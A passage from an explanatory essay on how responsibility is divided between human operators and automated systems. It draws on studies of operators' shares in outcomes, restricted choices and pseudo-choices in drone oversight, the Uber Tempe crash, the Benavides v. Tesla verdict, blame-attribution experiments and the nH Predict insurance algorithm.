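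A rational operator gives more weight to the better detector, whether that is the system or herself, so her share falls as the system improves and rises as her own detection improves. In the cases Douer and Meyer calculated, her share drops below 20 percent when the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally good, her share is about 40 to 60 percent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor, because a poor system gives her little reason to change her mind.

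The operator's share in the outcome also rises if the designers' priorities differed from hers. If she is very averse to false alarms, a system designed to flag anything remotely suspicious is less useful to her, even if it distinguishes signal from noise better than she does.

Douer and Meyer found that a human in the loop, who must approve an action, and a human on the loop, who can stop it, can have the same share in the outcome, because both weigh the same information to reach the same decision. But this result assumes that the operator is always attentive and has all the time she needs, and the two arrangements differ most when she isn't paying attention.

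### Two experiments with a factory inspector's task

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares real people with the ideal operator the model describes. In the experiment, 60 students at the researchers' university played quality inspectors in a factory. In each round, a rectangle representing an item appeared on a screen. Defective items had longer rectangles on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so participants could not be certain which kind they were seeing. A small square turned red if a classification system classified the item as defective and green if it classified it as intact. Participants then accepted or rejected the item. They gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

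For half of the participants, the lengths overlapped so much that these participants were relatively poor judges. Everyone worked with two systems for 100 rounds each, and the first 50 rounds were mainly for practice. The two systems classified 69 and 87 percent of items correctly, which by design roughly matched the accuracy of the weaker and stronger participants, respectively.

| Participants | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating of their contribution (1 to 7) |
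|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The measured shares moved in the predicted directions, and most were fairly close to the predictions. The exception was the weaker participants who used the better system. They should have left almost everything to it, but their share was nearly four times the optimum, apparently because they overestimated their own ability. They also performed worse than the system would have alone.

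This is the opposite of automation bias. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment intervened least when the recommendations were worst, whereas these students interfered too much with good ones. The factory task may have encouraged interference, because participants could see the rectangle and the screen showed them after every round whether they had been right. A person with the final say can make a system's decisions worse, so a larger share for the operator is not evidence of better oversight.

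In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder version of the task with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. The first was the better system from the first experiment. The second had its threshold set to miss very few defects, so it showed red for about 80 percent of items. Only half of those were defective, but 99 percent of the items it marked green were intact. The model predicted that the operator's share would rise from 12 percent with the first system to 73 percent with the second. The measured shares were 43 and 85 percent.

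Participants rightly discounted the red signals but made too little use of the green ones. A rational inspector would have accepted nearly every green item, but participants still relied heavily on the rectangle. An operator who learns that most of a system's alarms are false may also stop trusting it when it correctly reports that nothing is wrong.

Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Douer and Meyer conclude that the model can predict how people behave, and it does seem to predict where operators will contribute more and where less. But predicted shares can be far from the measured ones even when the correlation is high, and a designer who expected weak operators to have a 12 percent share would have been badly wrong.

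### How much operators think they contributed

After working with each system, participants rated whether they had used its indications, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. Their ratings followed the measured shares closely. However, a further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good participants thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If this holds outside the laboratory, a clerk whose bank praises its software may feel that she adds little even when she often overrules it. Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on their own performance, the system's performance and their share in the outcome.

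These questions concern contribution, but someone can contribute little to a decision and still think she should answer for it. Participants also rated whether a human who used the system "remains responsible for the classification process", which is closer to a measure of that belief. Weaker participants who had used the better system gave an average of 4.3 out of 7, although they had rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The two questions differ too much to compare directly, but the answers suggest that participants did not think a small contribution released a person from responsibility.

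### What the share leaves out

A clerk who never reads the files and tosses a coin for each applicant has a share of 1, because the flags don't predict the coin tosses. A clerk who reads every file carefully and agrees with the software each time because she finds it right has a share of 0, although she could have overruled it at any point. A clerk who always does the reverse of what the software recommends also has a share of 0, since the flags predict her choices perfectly. If a clerk refuses everybody, both entropies are zero and the share is undefined.

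The mathematics is sound. The coin-tosser does determine who gets a loan, and the careful clerk's bank would have made the same decisions without her. But the share can't establish whether an operator meets the power condition for fair blame, because that condition depends on what she could have done and the share reflects only what she tends to do. A score near zero could come from a clerk with no authority or from one with full authority who never had reason to use it.

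An older model by Chockler and Halpern, which Douer and Meyer discuss, treats the careful clerk differently. It scores a person by whether a different choice would have changed the outcome. A clerk with the final say therefore scores 1 even if she agreed with the software. Suppose instead that a loan needs approval from two clerks and both refuse. Neither could have changed the result alone, but each could have if the other had approved, so each scores one half. Douer and Meyer rejected this approach because it starts from a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas a designer needs an average over future cases. That objection has less force when the purpose is to decide whom to blame after the event.

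An average can also hide an operator's most important decisions. If a system flags 20 percent of cases and the operator overrules it once in 10,000 decisions, her share is about 0.002. If that one decision stops a warship from firing on an airliner, it matters more than all the others combined. Douer and Meyer argue that an operator's share will almost inevitably be small once systems are far better than people at the task, and that calling her responsible for their failures could expose her to unjustified liability and self-blame. They are right to warn against assuming that her presence matters, but a small share doesn't prove that her presence makes no difference.

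A more modest use of the measure is to check whether the clerk corrects the software's mistakes. If the software makes many mistakes and her share over thousands of files is still close to zero, she isn't correcting them. The bank should find out why before it tells applicants that a person checks every decision.

Douer and Meyer also describe limits to the formula. It assumes stable behaviour, so it can mislead if the operator is still learning or getting tired, although one can recalculate the share at different times. The model does not cover time pressure. The experiments involved mostly engineering undergraduates doing a simple task, so the findings may not apply to experienced staff making complicated decisions. Above all, the result is an average over many decisions and does not measure how responsible the operator was for any one of them.

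### Judging a single decision

The gap matters because people usually ask who was responsible after a particular disaster. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that nobody had acted on an earlier warning from the bank's internal risk systems. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities division resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should always have to leave their jobs after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, given how many warnings are false.

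One of the two measures for a single event estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the operator's own observations. It compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong: one from the system's output alone, one from the operator's observations alone, and one that optimally combines both. The operator's share of the information is high if the combined estimate is close to her own and far from the system's.

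The other measure scores how reasonable the operator's action was. It uses the combined probability to calculate the expected value of each available action, then compares the action the operator chose with the best one. The best action scores 1, and a clearly worse one scores close to 0.

In Douer and Meyer's example, 20 percent of cases are real signals. The system reports a signal, which by itself would put the probability of a real one at 72 percent. But the operator sees strong evidence of noise, which by itself would put it at only 1 percent. Combining the two gives 8 percent. She rejects the warning, but the signal was real. About 79 percent of the information came from her, so on that measure she had most of the causal responsibility. Yet with the costs and benefits in the example, rejecting the warning had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it −8.4, so her decision scores 1 for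 reasonableness despite the bad outcome.

The reasonableness score comes much closer to fair blame than the entropy measure, because it is based on what the operator knew at the time, not how things turned out. It would protect an employee who dismissed a warning on good evidence. It would also count against one who followed a warning that all her other evidence contradicted, and who could otherwise say she had only followed the system.

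The score depends on how much the operator herself values each result. If a clerk's manager penalises every override, approving a bad refusal may be the clerk's best option, and she scores 1 even though the applicant suffers. That score may be fair to her, since she lacked independence, but an investigator who looked only at the score would miss the manager's part in the refusal. The score also takes the operator's information as given, so it cannot distinguish an employee who was never offered training from one who skipped it.

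The formula's result also depends on the units, because it compares exponentials of the expected values. In the example, accepting the warning scores almost exactly 0, but it scores about 0.2 if one divides every cost and benefit by ten, which changes nothing about the choice. Investigators would have to agree on a scale before they could compare two operators. Douer and Meyer explain what one would need to know to apply their measures to UBS, including how often its warnings were false and how well employees could detect fraud without them, but they do not attempt the calculation.

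### Taking options away from a drone's overseer

A system can reduce an operator's share in the outcome by performing better than she does or by giving her fewer options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how losing options affects an operator's own sense of responsibility, using an online simulation in which 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights, along with readings such as wind speed, altitude and battery level. Near the end of each flight a problem arose, such as rising wind, a camera failure or an obstacle. Ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. Some participants could select any of the six. For others, a simulated AI greyed out the options it classified as unsafe, leaving four,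 two or one.

In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left that action available. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants with a single option saved more drones and decided faster than those with two, four or six. Their greater accuracy was almost inevitable, because the only button they could press was always the right one. But they also felt less responsible for the final crash than the other groups did. Those groups did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy or felt responsibility.

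Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants with one option did not make up for feeling less responsible by blaming the developer more. Faas and colleagues say that ratings of the AI's responsibility were also unchanged, but they report a significant difference in those ratings between the groups with one and six options. People apparently do not treat responsibility as a fixed total, where feeling less of it themselves means assigning more to someone else. These were the participants' own feelings, and onlookers or jurors might assign the blame differently.

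The final flight makes the results harder to interpret. No participant could have saved the drone on that flight, so those with two, four or six options had no more power over the crash than those with one. They still felt more responsible for it, perhaps because their choices had mattered in the nine earlier flights. But the four conditions for fair blame rule out blaming any participant for the last crash. An operator's sense of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that she had real control.

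An earlier report on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), found that people with only one option felt less autonomous than all the others, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six. These differences grew over the ten flights. Among participants who did have a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, though doing well may have made them feel more in control. The experiment took about 40 minutes, so it is only weak evidence of how someone would feel after a year in such a job.

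Faas and colleagues cite a workplace case study by Strich and others in which loan officers had to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began to alter the details to get the result they wanted. The entropy measure would assign a share of 0 to an officer who alters the data and then accepts the system's output, even if she has decided the case herself. She has regained influence only by hiding it, and the bank doesn't know that it has lost control over the decision.

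### Safety, real choice and pseudo-choices

Faas and colleagues describe a dilemma for designers of human-in-the-loop systems. Removing dangerous options protects people from a tired or distracted operator. It also weakens the connection between the operator's actions and the outcome, which undermines her moral responsibility, one of the main reasons for having her there. In the extreme case, she has only one option but is still blamed if it is wrong.

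The seriousness of the dilemma depends on how often the AI is wrong. The AI made no mistakes in the first nine flights, so the experiment shows the benefit of restricting choice but not the drawback. If a system offers one action and is right 90 percent of the time, the operator cannot save the drone in the other 10 percent, however well she understands the problem. With all six options she might save it, but she might also crash drones that the system would have saved. Designers would need to know which happens more often, and they can't learn this from a simulation with a perfect AI.

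Faas and colleagues see some promise in a compromise in which the designer removes useless actions but leaves the operator a meaningful decision. Participants with only two options felt as responsible as those with six, but they were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy improved only when the AI left no choice at all. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether rules should require human oversight when safety restrictions undermine the overseer's responsibility and her involvement brings little benefit.

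The compromise also creates a temptation to offer pseudo-choices, which look like decisions but give the operator no real way to improve the outcome. A drone company could give the operator one sensible option and one disastrous one, and say that a human decides. A loan clerk also has a pseudo-choice if the only alternative to approving a refusal is to send it to a supervisor who always approves it. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and his co-authors build on, argue that such oversight is neither effective nor morally responsible and should not satisfy regulators.

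Pseudo-choices are especially dangerous because they may mislead even the operator. Participants who had several useless options in the tenth flight felt more responsible than those who had one. A company could exploit this by adding buttons that do nothing, and its operators might then accept blame for accidents they could not have prevented.

The entropy measure would not reliably detect the trick. If operators never press the useless buttons, their share stays at 0, as it should. If they sometimes press them by mistake, their share rises and more drones crash. To find out whether a choice is real, an investigator has to determine whether a well-informed operator could have used one of the options to prevent the harm in the time she had.

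## Drivers of partly automated cars

An inquiry of this kind followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with experimental software that did all the driving on mapped routes. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was "on the loop" rather than "in the loop" because the car kept moving whether or not she did anything. Uber had designed the software and, as its deployer, also set her working conditions.

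The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the fullest account of the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency had the car's sensor data and video of the road and of Vasquez, so it could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in unusual detail.

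### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles an hour.

The software predicted an object's path from its classification of the object and a record of the object's earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle, for example, would continue along its lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

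| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
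| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | One-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The software kept discarding Herzberg's positions, which together would have shown someone crossing the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, so it could predict such a crossing only by consistently classifying the person as a pedestrian and measuring their movement.

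The software calculated 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent, too late for the car to stop within the limits that Uber had set. Uber allowed the software to brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, although the car could brake harder. At 43 miles an hour, the car needed about 87 feet to stop at that rate, even if it reached that rate immediately, but it had only about 73 feet.

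Uber had also built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During that second the software would check the hazard, or the operator would take over, but nothing alerted Vasquez that the second had begun. When it ended, the software could not prevent the crash with the braking it was permitted to use. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

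Uber's system reported no faults during the trip in Tempe. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, that many accidents happen when everything in a system works as intended. The last second before the crash is a good example, since Uber had chosen the delay, the braking limit and the late alert.

### The safeguards Uber removed

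The Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's system because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the original impact and the automatic braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a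 dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

Uber had removed a human safeguard as well. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person and installed a tablet to make the recording easier, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or remind her to look up. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

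Uber prohibited operators from using a phone while operating a test car and could dismiss anyone who broke the rule. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

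### What the operator was doing

A television programme was streaming to Vasquez's phone account throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put her phone. Her longest look came one lap before the crash, on the same street, and lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 miles an hour to travel a third of a mile. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before the impact, just before the sensors first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

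The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure accounts for the bend the car was coming out of, where drivers tend not to look beyond their own lane.

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", but a police test showed that the street was not too dark for a driver to see Herzberg. Police repeated the drive at night with an officer standing in for Herzberg, and the officer at the wheel could see her colleague from 637 feet away. The driver was going at 5 miles an hour and knew to look for someone, so the test doesn't show that Vasquez should have noticed Herzberg at that distance. In video from the car, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, but the camera recorded less than a person would have seen.

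The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way to address "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

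Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing. The state did not review developers' safety plans before letting them test on public roads.

The NTSB does not assign fault, though its statement of probable cause reads like a verdict against Vasquez, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its detailed findings are also less one-sided than that statement. Two of the 19 findings concern her inattention, and in seven the agency criticises decisions or practices at Uber.

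### What happened in law

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber and passed the criminal case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) concluded in a short letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She returned the case and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

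In September 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Nearly three years later she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was bound to happen once it put her in the car without a second employee.

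Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at, saying that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records showed no such use. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to choose between these accounts. In all of them she was not watching the road, but the difference matters because an employer that expects operators to read messages while they monitor the road has helped to distract them.

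### Was it fair to blame Vasquez?

Vasquez had the relevant knowledge. Her training lasted at least three weeks, covered the system's limitations and included practice with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and she and other operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Even if she did not know about the one-second delay, she knew that the software was unfinished and that she was there to take over from it. She was also able to do so, because the software disengaged as soon as she braked, steered or accelerated.

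The alert gave the driver 0.2 seconds, which was too little time for anyone to prevent the crash. But her job was to watch the road continuously, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and not to wait for an alert. If she had been watching, she would have had two to four seconds to react. She looked up too late because of her own earlier choice, and Aristotle thought people could be responsible for this sort of carelessness.

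Her difficulty was staying attentive while a machine did the work, the problem Bainbridge described. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Independence was not a serious problem in the usual sense, since nobody had told her to watch television and she had no recommendation to resist.

That would be a good excuse for someone whose mind had wandered while she was facing the road, but it is a much weaker one for someone who started a television programme before the drive and looked down for a third of the trip. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. She had accepted payment to do that, and her employer had forbidden what distracted her. Most people would blame the driver of an ordinary car who killed someone while watching a show. Vasquez had, if anything, more reason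 to be careful, because she knew she was supervising an experiment on a public street.

So she meets the four conditions, and it was fair to blame her for failing to watch the road. That doesn't mean she should be held responsible for everything that went wrong.

### The case against Uber

Uber gave one person a task that people are known to do badly, and removed most of what would have protected the public if she failed. Each decision had a technical or commercial reason. The delay reduced false alarms, switching off Volvo's systems avoided conflicting commands, and using one operator instead of two allowed more testing. But all of these decisions relied on the operator to catch what the car missed, and removing her colleague made it less likely that she would.

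Uber also meets the four conditions, and more clearly than Vasquez does. It trained operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for them. It had caught 18 operators using phones even though it seldom checked, so it had good reason to suspect others. It could have changed the design and the staffing, and it had months rather than seconds to do so.

Uber's later changes suggest that it could have avoided the crash by taking practical precautions. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on, removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. In Uber's own simulation, the updated software began to brake more than four seconds before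 the original impact and avoided Herzberg. However, the resumed tests were limited to 25 miles an hour, so they could not show whether removing the delay would cause dangerous false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

Until shortly before the crash, Uber paid a second person to sit beside the operator. This weakens its best defence, which is that it trained Vasquez, forbade phones and could not have someone beside her. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to its report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He thought complacency had affected the company as well as the operator, because Uber dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

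Kroll and colleagues would generally assume that the people operating a system are acting in good faith and making the best judgments they can. This assumption is sensible for a designer, because if Uber had replaced Vasquez with someone more conscientious, the next distracted operator would still have been in the same car with the same missing safeguards. It is too generous as a rule for assigning blame, since it would excuse an operator who knowingly ignored her only important duty.

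Both Vasquez and Uber were seriously at fault, but only Vasquez was criminally prosecuted. She doesn't quite fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had real control over the car in the seconds before the crash. The outcome was unfair mostly because Uber was held responsible for so little.

### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil case in Florida, a jury considered the responsibility of both the driver and the manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. According to the electric-car news site Electrek, the Tesla ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash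 killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's total of about $243 million was nearly three times the roughly $86 million corresponding to McGee's share of the compensation, although the jury found him twice as responsible. The difference is due to the punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct and are not divided by share of responsibility.

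The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let people use it on other roads, and that its marketing encouraged them to trust the system too much. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla said no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

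McGee and Vasquez differ mainly in what they knew. Vasquez was a trained employee in a car she knew was experimental, while McGee was a customer who had bought a finished product. If Tesla's marketing gave him a false idea of what Autopilot could do, Tesla is partly responsible for his ignorance. But nobody needs to understand Autopilot to know that searching the floor for a phone at 60 miles an hour is dangerous. His mistaken trust may explain why he felt safe without excusing him. A verdict that assigns most of the fault to him and a substantial part to Tesla seems reasonable.

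Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Several business and legal groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in August.

One of them, the Washington Legal Foundation, objects mainly to the punitive damages. In its *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation's lawyer points out that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That alone is not a strong argument, since a company can be responsible for a third of a harm and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The real disagreement is over the foundation's other claim, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would settle the matter if it were true.

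The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects to the finding of liability itself, arguing that the verdict would expand product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The concern is understandable, because a manufacturer could become liable for leaving out any feature that a jury later considered useful. But common practice is a poor guide to safety when a whole industry asks drivers to do something they do badly. The argument would also have helped Uber much less, because Uber had switched off emergency braking that came as standard on the Volvo.

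### How onlookers assign blame after a handoff

The first headlines after the Tempe crash blamed Uber, but within a few days the coverage shifted to the driver's distraction, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). There was good evidence against the driver, but experiments can test whether people would blame her even without it.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants to divide the blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared a car and both made mistakes, participants blamed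 the machine less than the human. The Tempe crash is an example of the second case, since the software failed to predict Herzberg's path and Vasquez failed to intervene.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues examined whether people make allowance for the difficulty of the driver's task. They asked participants how responsible the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer were for a crash. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

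The legal scholar Joseph Avery found a similar pattern when a machine hands control to a person. *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* describes one experiment about a crash involving a partly automated car and another about a racially biased bail decision that a person made with an algorithm's help. In both, people eligible for jury service placed more fault on the human operator than on the machine, its developers or the company, even when the operator was at such a disadvantage that she probably could not have met any reasonable standard of care. This "fumble bias", as Avery calls it, appeared whether he asked about blame, cause or legal liability. When one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally, so the handoff alone can't explain the result.

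These findings don't entirely agree. Awad and colleagues found that people can blame a machine more than a human when only the machine makes a mistake, whereas Avery's participants assigned most of the fault to the human operator even when she had little chance of preventing the crash. The results may be compatible if Avery's participants regarded any failure to prevent the crash as the operator's mistake. That would be a serious error, because it treats a person who could not have responded in time like one who could have but didn't.

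The evidence is mixed on whether better information would help. In a further study, Avery found that teaching people about handoffs might partly correct the bias. But participants in Beckers and colleagues' research already understood that the driver was less able to respond, and they still blamed the driver most. Besides hearing that the task was hard, jurors may need to be told explicitly that a person is less blameworthy for failing at something she could hardly have done.

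Avery thinks people assign more fault to whoever seems more capable of moral choice, and he found a significant correlation between perceived moral capacity and assigned fault. This helps explain why people assign little blame to a machine. It is less clear why they also assign little to its developers, who are human too. Perhaps the developers are too far from the accident for people to picture what they did wrong.

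Vasquez looked away when she could have prevented the crash, so none of these experiments shows that people blamed her unfairly. But many people would apparently also blame an operator who was watching the road and had only the 0.2 seconds after the alert to react, which is more worrying.

Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient towards faulty machines if allowed to set the standards for shared-control cars, and suggested national rules instead. The *Benavides* jury assigned most of the fault to the human, as the experiments would predict, but it was not lenient towards the manufacturer. Jurors hear days of evidence about a company's decisions, while participants in an experiment usually read a short description of a crash. However, a single verdict can't show how juries generally behave, and a case that settles, as Uber's did, never reaches a jury.

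## An insurer's length-of-stay algorithm and its human reviewers

A patient whose health insurer stops paying for her care usually doesn't know who made the decision or whether software was involved. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the operator was clearly Rafaela Vasquez, who was alone in the car and on camera.

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Its owner, NaviHealth, manages this kind of care for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers cover older and disabled Americans at public expense. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more of the money if members use less care. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. Humana and several regional insurers have used its services too. Most of what the public knows about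 the tool comes from Ross and Herman (2023), two reporters at the health news site STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. Most of the employees spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

### From a prediction to a denial

The process starts with a case manager, usually a nurse or therapist. Ross and Herman describe one handling the file of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. She enters his diagnoses and answers questions about how well he can use a spoon, read a newspaper and get to the toilet. The software compares him with similar patients in a database of six million and, within minutes, estimates a stay of 17 days.

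The case manager then collects his medical records and talks to him and the nursing home about the date. As it approaches, she asks for more time or recommends that payment stop. A NaviHealth physician, called a medical director, makes the final decision. If the physician refuses to pay for further care, the patient receives a notice that payment will end. He can appeal to an outside contractor that settles such disputes for Medicare, and further appeals can eventually reach a federal judge.

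Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone in Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in June 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing home care, stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in asserting that she had recovered enough that she did not meet Medicare's criteria. But her medical notes from that month recorded pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

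Walter stayed and appealed, but she used up her life savings and had to enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for over three weeks of care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a NaviHealth document that matches her case. It concerns an unnamed patient who entered a nursing home on 3 June 2019 with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said the denial came on the 17th day.

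An estimate of 16.6 days is a sensible reason to examine Walter again on about the 17th day, but it isn't evidence that she had recovered, because NaviHealth calculated it before anyone could know how her recovery would go. The estimate also reflects how long similar patients stayed on average, so it will be too short for many sicker patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some of the earlier patients will have left because they couldn't afford to stay. A tool that learns from their records will count the day their money ran out as the day they were ready to go home.

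### How a target can replace an order

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth set its case managers a target for 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the days nH Predict had estimated. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent. The target applied to the combined stays of all of a case manager's patients, so if the software estimated a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed no more than 101.

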